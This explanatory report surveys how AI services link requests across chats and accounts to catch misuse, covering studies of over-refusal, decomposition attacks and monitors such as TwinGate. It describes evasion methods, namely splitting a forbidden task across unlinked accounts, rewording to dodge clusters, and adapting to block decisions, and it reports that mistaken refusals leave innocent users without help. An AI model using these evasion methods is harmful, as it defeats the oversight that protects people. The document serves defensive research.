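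When a user edits a message, the service can keep the earlier version on its servers and let the moderator read it. That would catch someone who keeps editing a forbidden request until it works, but most edits probably correct a typo or add a missing detail. A new chat starts with an empty history, so detecting a repeated request there requires records from earlier conversations.

### When the model misread the user

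A system that treated users as suspect for the rest of the chat after one refusal would be easy to build, but it would fail many innocent people. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. They listed the information each user needed and measured how much of it 14 models provided.

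The first answers covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of it, depending on the model. After follow-ups clarified the purpose, coverage rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. By the end, thirteen models had provided more than when the user explained everything in the first message, though this compares several answers with one.

The user's next message made a large difference. Answers had 16.4 percentage points more coverage than the model's average when the user explained the purpose, but 7.1 points less, with no gain in safety, when the user complained about the refusal. Users who are annoyed by a mistaken refusal may therefore get less help.

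The share of conversations with at least one harmful answer also rose as users clarified, from 7.9% after the first answer to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, but harm scores rose less when the user didn't clarify anything, so the clarifications themselves probably contributed.

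Zheng and colleagues wrote their users to be innocent, but a service doesn't know whether its users are. If an honest user and a liar type the same explanation, every check that reads only the conversation has to treat them alike, for the same reason that a last-message check can't separate the context-switch twins. The moderator that Mishra and colleagues propose has a related weakness, because refusals become less frequent both when a user gets past them by persisting and when a user clears up a misunderstanding.

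A more workable approach is to attach the refusal to the content. The chatbot can take the explanation at face value and answer whatever would be acceptable even if the explanation were false. If a member says the Sproutomatic question was for a school project on advertising, the chatbot can help with the dancing carrot but still withhold the number of capfuls. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes training a vision-language model in a similar way, on conversations of up to ten turns. In its example, a request is spread over four turns. The original model drifts into unsafe advice, while the trained model keeps withholding the harmful details and offers safer alternatives.

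Models differ a lot in how well they complete permitted tasks while avoiding forbidden ones. Asif and colleagues gave each agent permitted tasks that closely matched the forbidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% of the permitted tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74%. Sol also carried out fewer forbidden actions.

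## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

If a service can tell that one person sent two requests in different chats or from different accounts, it can consider the first when judging the second. This could often matter, because many of WildChat's story writers revised their prompts in new chats and many suspended Roblox users probably switched accounts.

### What a service can link

The simplest way to link requests is by account, since everything a person sends while logged in can go into one history, whether typed, spoken or photographed. Linking two accounts takes other evidence, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address, activity at matching times, or similar requests. This evidence is rarely conclusive, because a family may share a card and a dormitory may share an internet address.

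AI companies publish little about how they weigh this evidence. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Safeguards Analyst, Account Abuse* mentions "identity and account-linking signals" built from graph-based data. In such a graph, each account is a point, and a line joins any two accounts that have something in common. If one person opened several accounts with the same card, the points for those accounts would all be joined to one another.

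Linking is harder when people use a model through another company's product, because thousands of them may share that company's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This code stays the same for each end user without revealing their name or email address. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so the developer has to send it separately with text requests, image requests and live voice sessions. If the gardening forum sends it only with text, OpenAI can't use it to connect a member's blocked question with the picture the same member requests a minute later.

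### From a flag to a ban

The filters on OpenAI's image generator judge individual requests, but for biological risks OpenAI also adds the image monitor's findings to the signals it uses to detect continuing misuse. A series of suspicious pictures can presumably add to the evidence from typed messages, even if no single item would justify a suspension. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a similar link for its other products, where blocking an answer also triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one.

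OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles content flagged for possible violence. Trained staff look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for a closer look or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may try to stop the person opening new ones. Users can appeal.

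OpenAI has a separate set of responses for people who use its models through a developer's product. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs more checks, so the user doesn't see the start of an answer it later blocks. If it is confident of a violation, it blocks the user's safety identifier completely, and it currently can't unblock one. OpenAI also warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to GPT-5, including for customers who did nothing wrong.

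Anthropic combines automatic classifiers with human review, and it can disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. It also reviews summaries of many interactions together, because a single request may not be enough to identify misuse. In its example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage measures how often bans were mistaken, because someone with a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal and an honest user may not bother. The 11.4 million also includes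 bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

Google's responses depend on the product. According to *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API for developers, Google may send a consistently suspicious project to a human reviewer. It may then contact the developer, limit or suspend access, or, as a last resort, close the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats attempts to get round safety protections as misuse, so even failed attempts may count against a user.

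A service can only link requests it still has. Google sets out different rules for its cloud customers, which the table compares with those for the Gemini API:

| Service | What Google keeps for abuse monitoring | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, if a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
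| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and answers, inside the customer's own environment | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

There are exceptions. For example, Google by default doesn't log prompts sent to most of its own models by customers who have negotiated a master agreement.

### Detecting a task split into pieces

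Decomposition is the strongest reason for a service to link requests, because each request may be allowed on its own, just as the newspaper's puzzle assistant can help with single clues. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers with about thirty targets had divided a hacking operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

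Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for defences against this. They wanted questions for which an attacker really needs a powerful model, and measured

uplift = share of tasks completed by attacking the strong model − share the weak model completes alone

The researchers started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept those that met three conditions: several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer, and weaker models were nearly always wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The answer key therefore depends on agreement between models, which could all be wrong about the same question.

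GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked them directly, mostly because it refused to answer. Decomposition raised the figure to 50.6%. The questions are multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

The pieces were hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard 3 ranked a piece of a forbidden question above a piece of a permitted one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 76%. The permitted questions also came from a collection about hazardous biology, which made the two kinds harder to tell apart.

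Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of single prompts. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, so that harmless prompts couldn't push out earlier evidence. A language model then judged these prompts together. With a large Llama model as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. With the smaller trained guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the history was much more useful to a judge that could reason about it. Large numbers of harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms. The method also depends on the service being able to trace every prompt to one user, which it can't do if the user has several unlinked accounts.

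### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

A service can also compare requests without knowing who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while traffic is arriving:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector.
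3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious, or if enough suspicious requests from other sessions have collected in the cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then decides whether to refuse the latest request.

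Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. In a made-up example where a million earlier requests form 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. Few requests reached the language model, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers split hacking tasks across accounts and hid them in a stream of harmless requests to coding and web agents. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, depending on its settings, and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations (the false block rate). The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of attacks at a false block rate of 2.72%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught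 55%. The new monitor's false block rate was 1.47% at that ratio.

The improvement is real, but a false block rate of 1.47% is high. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, it means interrupting 400 of the harmless ones. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, and by then the attacker may have most of what they need. Real services probably have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

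Six testers then spent two months attacking the system, with full access to its scores and clusters. Varying the vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, and ambiguous requests that stayed in memory too long caused false blocks. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems.

The testers also found that the monitor caught people who kept rewording one forbidden request, although the researchers hadn't designed it for that. They reused variants of the same wording across sessions, even under new user names, so the monitor gathered more related evidence over time. This is the most direct evidence that linking helps against ordinary attempts to get blocked content back in, but it comes from testers with hacking tasks, and the study didn't include screenshots or recordings.

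### TwinGate and inherited decisions

Requests that belong to the same task may look unrelated. Questions about an Italian river and a Greek letter could come from the same crossword, but an ordinary embedding would place them far apart. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to place requests by purpose instead. Training moves pieces of the same forbidden task closer together and away from harmless requests. It doesn't group the harmless requests together, because that would distort the differences between ordinary topics.

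TwinGate computes two vectors for each request, s for its literal meaning and z for its purpose, and compares them with the vectors of all stored requests:

- if the largest s · s(earlier) is above one threshold, it repeats its decision on that earlier request
- otherwise, if the largest z · z(earlier) is above a second threshold, it blocks the request
- otherwise, it allows the request.

Because later requests inherit the earlier decision, TwinGate doesn't treat repeats of a popular harmless question as parts of a plan. If it has allowed one person's request for a pancake recipe, it allows the next person's too. But a wrong decision can also carry over to later users.

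On tasks absent from its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of forbidden tasks and wrongly blocked under 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came on average at the 2.65th piece, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, lowered the share of tasks caught to 51%. TwinGate cut a persistent automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose to only 16% when the attacker reworded every piece, and to 18% when the attacker had a full copy of the system.

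Memory limits how many past requests a system can store for comparison. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could store about 6 million, and a service with 1,000 requests a second would reach that number in 100 minutes. Merging similar old entries helped. Detection still worked well when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but it became much worse at a tenth.

TwinGate has no information about who sent a request, so it can block someone's request because of one similar request from a stranger. The harmless requests in the test came mostly from general collections of instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how often TwinGate would block innocent people who need the same pieces as an attacker.

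### Who receives the answers

Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, also led *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), a study of what any such system can achieve. The study distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they came from one account. An access coalition is a person or team who can put the answers together. To stop decomposition, the service needs to know the coalitions, but it can observe only the linkable groups.

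Coalitions and groups don't always match. A reader with thirty unlinked accounts is one coalition split across thirty groups, so a service that judges each group separately misses that reader. When everyone at a public library uses the same login, many coalitions fall into one group, and the service may mistake the visitors for one person collecting a whole crossword.

Suppose thirty accounts each ask for the answer to a different clue in today's puzzle. They may belong to thirty people, each stuck on one clue, or to one person who copies all the answers into a grid at home. If the words, accounts and times are the same in both cases, any rule based on them leads to the same decisions. A rule that stops the cheat would therefore also refuse at least one of the thirty honest people.

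A more capable model doesn't solve this. The service could compute embeddings, examine the model's internal vectors or draft an answer and check it, but the results would be the same in both cases because the requests are the same. Evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable proof that one person owns all thirty accounts, could separate the cases.

The proof covers attackers who leave no such evidence. Many attackers will be careless, and thirty accounts that open within an hour and work through the clues in order would look suspicious to almost any monitor. Sun and colleagues let the defence use such patterns, but they claim that nothing guarantees an attacker will leave one.

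### What it costs to stop an attack

Since some innocent people need the same pieces as an attacker, Sun and colleagues measure false blocks separately for two kinds of harmless request:

- matched-control denial (MCD) is the share of blocked requests among harmless ones that ask for a piece an attacker would need
- background block rate (BBR) is the share of blocked requests among all other harmless ones.

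Suppose nine honest readers and one cheat ask for the answer to 14 across, and the service can't tell which is which. The cheat needs every answer, so blocking this one is enough. But to be sure of stopping the cheat, the service has to refuse all ten people. If it tosses a coin and refuses either everyone or no one, it blocks 4.5 honest readers on average and the cheat succeeds half the time. In general, if each attacker tries once and nothing distinguishes the attack, the best possible result is

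attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

where B is the average number of matched harmless requests the service is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. D is as low as possible if the service picks the piece of each task that the fewest innocent people request.

In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 matched requests, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of them. If the defence can block only 1%, or about 114 requests, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94%. This is the rate for an ideal defence that knows exactly which piece each request provides.

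The result is much better if honest users return under identities the service recognises and the attacker uses new ones. The service can then refuse unfamiliar accounts and allow familiar ones. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tried, this stopped all single-attempt attacks while blocking only 0.8% of matched requests. However, the users it blocks are newcomers, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely real traffic resembles this arrangement.

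Retries remove much of this advantage. To keep an attacker from getting a piece, the service has to block every attempt, and it also blocks innocent people who try again. If everyone may make R attempts, β is the share of matched requests the service may block, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every single-attempt attack, then

attack success rate = 1 − β ÷ (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

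with a minimum of 0. For the favourable arrangement, d is 0.8%. With β at 1%, attack success is 0 with one attempt, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this increase arises because the formula counts another false block each time the same innocent person is refused. If the service instead counts each person once, and only if none of their attempts gets through, the best attack success rate doesn't depend on R. Which count is fairer depends on how much a temporary refusal bothers people.

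Attackers can also learn from retries, because each decision to block or allow a request shows them what gets through. In a simulation, an attacker who adapted to these decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't. The service's operator learns much less, because they can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent user.

### Testing ten policies

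To test real defences, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 programming tasks with a forbidden hacking goal, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it as a whole, a model would supply its pieces separately, and they could generate enough harmless requests to match every piece. This left 91 tasks with 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests. They added ordinary requests from WildChat and other public collections as background traffic.

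For each piece, they rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker and changed nothing that the defence could observe. A policy therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the attacker's requests. They set limits of 1% for MCD and 0.5% for BBR, and chose each policy's threshold on separate tasks. The table shows the results for one attempt per piece on 20 families of related tasks, with the attack success rate averaged over the families:

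| Policy | Attack success | MCD | BBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts, with a language model as judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary, with a language model as judge | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.135% |
| Earlier requests and task descriptions, with a language model as judge | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
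| Record of pieces requested, with a language model as judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece (privileged) | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

None of the ten policies both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limits. The best policy that stayed within them, the running summary, let 97.6% of attacks through. The privileged policy stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. It also relied on the researchers' own list of which request provides which piece, and no real service would have that list.

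The clustering policy is adapted from Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor. Its poor result doesn't contradict theirs, because the harmless traffic in their test was mostly ordinary software work, which is easier to tell apart from an attack. The calibration also set the thresholds for this policy and TwinGate so high that neither blocked anything. The table therefore shows how these methods performed under strict limits and on the hardest kind of traffic.

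How well these policies work depends heavily on how many innocent people want the same pieces. In tests on 11 further families of tasks, with about 11.6 matched harmless requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through at the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one matched harmless request for each attack request, the running summary held attack success to 40% at the first attempt, but this rose to 84% by the fifth. Decomposition may therefore be easier to stop when the pieces are unusual.

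Sun and colleagues deliberately made attack requests indistinguishable from harmless ones, so the test can't show how often real attackers blend in this well. The tasks and matched requests were also synthetic. Outsiders can't check how realistic the test is, because public chat collections don't show who combines answers from several accounts.

### How many harmless requests are blocked in total

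A service usually has far more background requests than matched ones. To get the total rate of false blocks, Sun and colleagues weight the two rates by their shares of harmless traffic:

total false block rate = share × MCD + (1 − share) × BBR

where "share" is the proportion of harmless requests that ask for a piece an attacker would need. If this is 2% and both rates are at their limits, then

0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.51%

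The service would block about 5,100 of every million harmless requests, or 0.51%. Of these, 200 would be matched requests and the other 4,900 would be unrelated to any forbidden task. That is a high rate for a defence that lets nearly all the attacks through. Anthropic's text filter refuses at most 0.05% of its production traffic, about a tenth of that rate.

A low total can also hide a high refusal rate for one group. With the same 2% share, the privileged policy would stop every attack and block about 4,470 harmless requests in a million, fewer than the limits allow. But all of those blocks would fall on the 20,000 requests that resemble pieces of an attack. In this test, those requests come from programmers doing legitimate work, and the service would refuse more than one in five of them.

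### Identity, permission and privacy

Sun and colleagues' result depends on attackers being able to use identities the service can't link. Verifying every user's identity would make that much harder, because a ban could then follow a person to a new account. It would also shut out people who have no suitable documents or who need to stay anonymous, and the service would hold a record of everyone's questions under their real names. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible way to reduce these problems. In principle, such a credential could prove that someone has only one account without revealing who they are. Neither approach would stop several people from each using their own account and sharing the answers.

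A service can instead make new accounts expensive, since at present they can be cheap enough to use in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training rival models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026), and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

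If every new account required a $5 payment (an invented price), a network of that size would cost at least $100,000 to set up. Someone who needed only 25 accounts would pay $125, which is little for a serious criminal, though even $5 could put off a student. A fee therefore works better against large operations than against one determined person. Limits on the number of requests have a similar weakness, because a person who needs only a few answers may never reach them.

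Scoped authorisation means giving sensitive abilities only to approved people for a stated purpose. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work. These programmes let a service be stricter with everyone else while approved experts keep working. But people have to apply, and a hobbyist or a researcher at a small institution may find it harder to qualify. Stricter safeguards also create problems for people outside the programme. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI may also limit access temporarily while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

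Linking requests over time requires some kind of record, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep one. When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that it needed to compare requests to find sophisticated misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies objected and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic changed the policy less than three months after the launch.

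Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring with the option to store the records in a cloud account that the customer controls. Customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they can also choose fully automated review, so that nobody at Anthropic reads their data. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal purposes without any retention for a limited time. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor use without keeping prompts or answers.

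These arrangements could still detect a pattern within one company's traffic. A task spread across several companies' accounts is harder to detect, because some information has to leave each company's storage for comparison. An embedding or a suspicion score reveals less than a full transcript, but still reveals something about what an employee asked.
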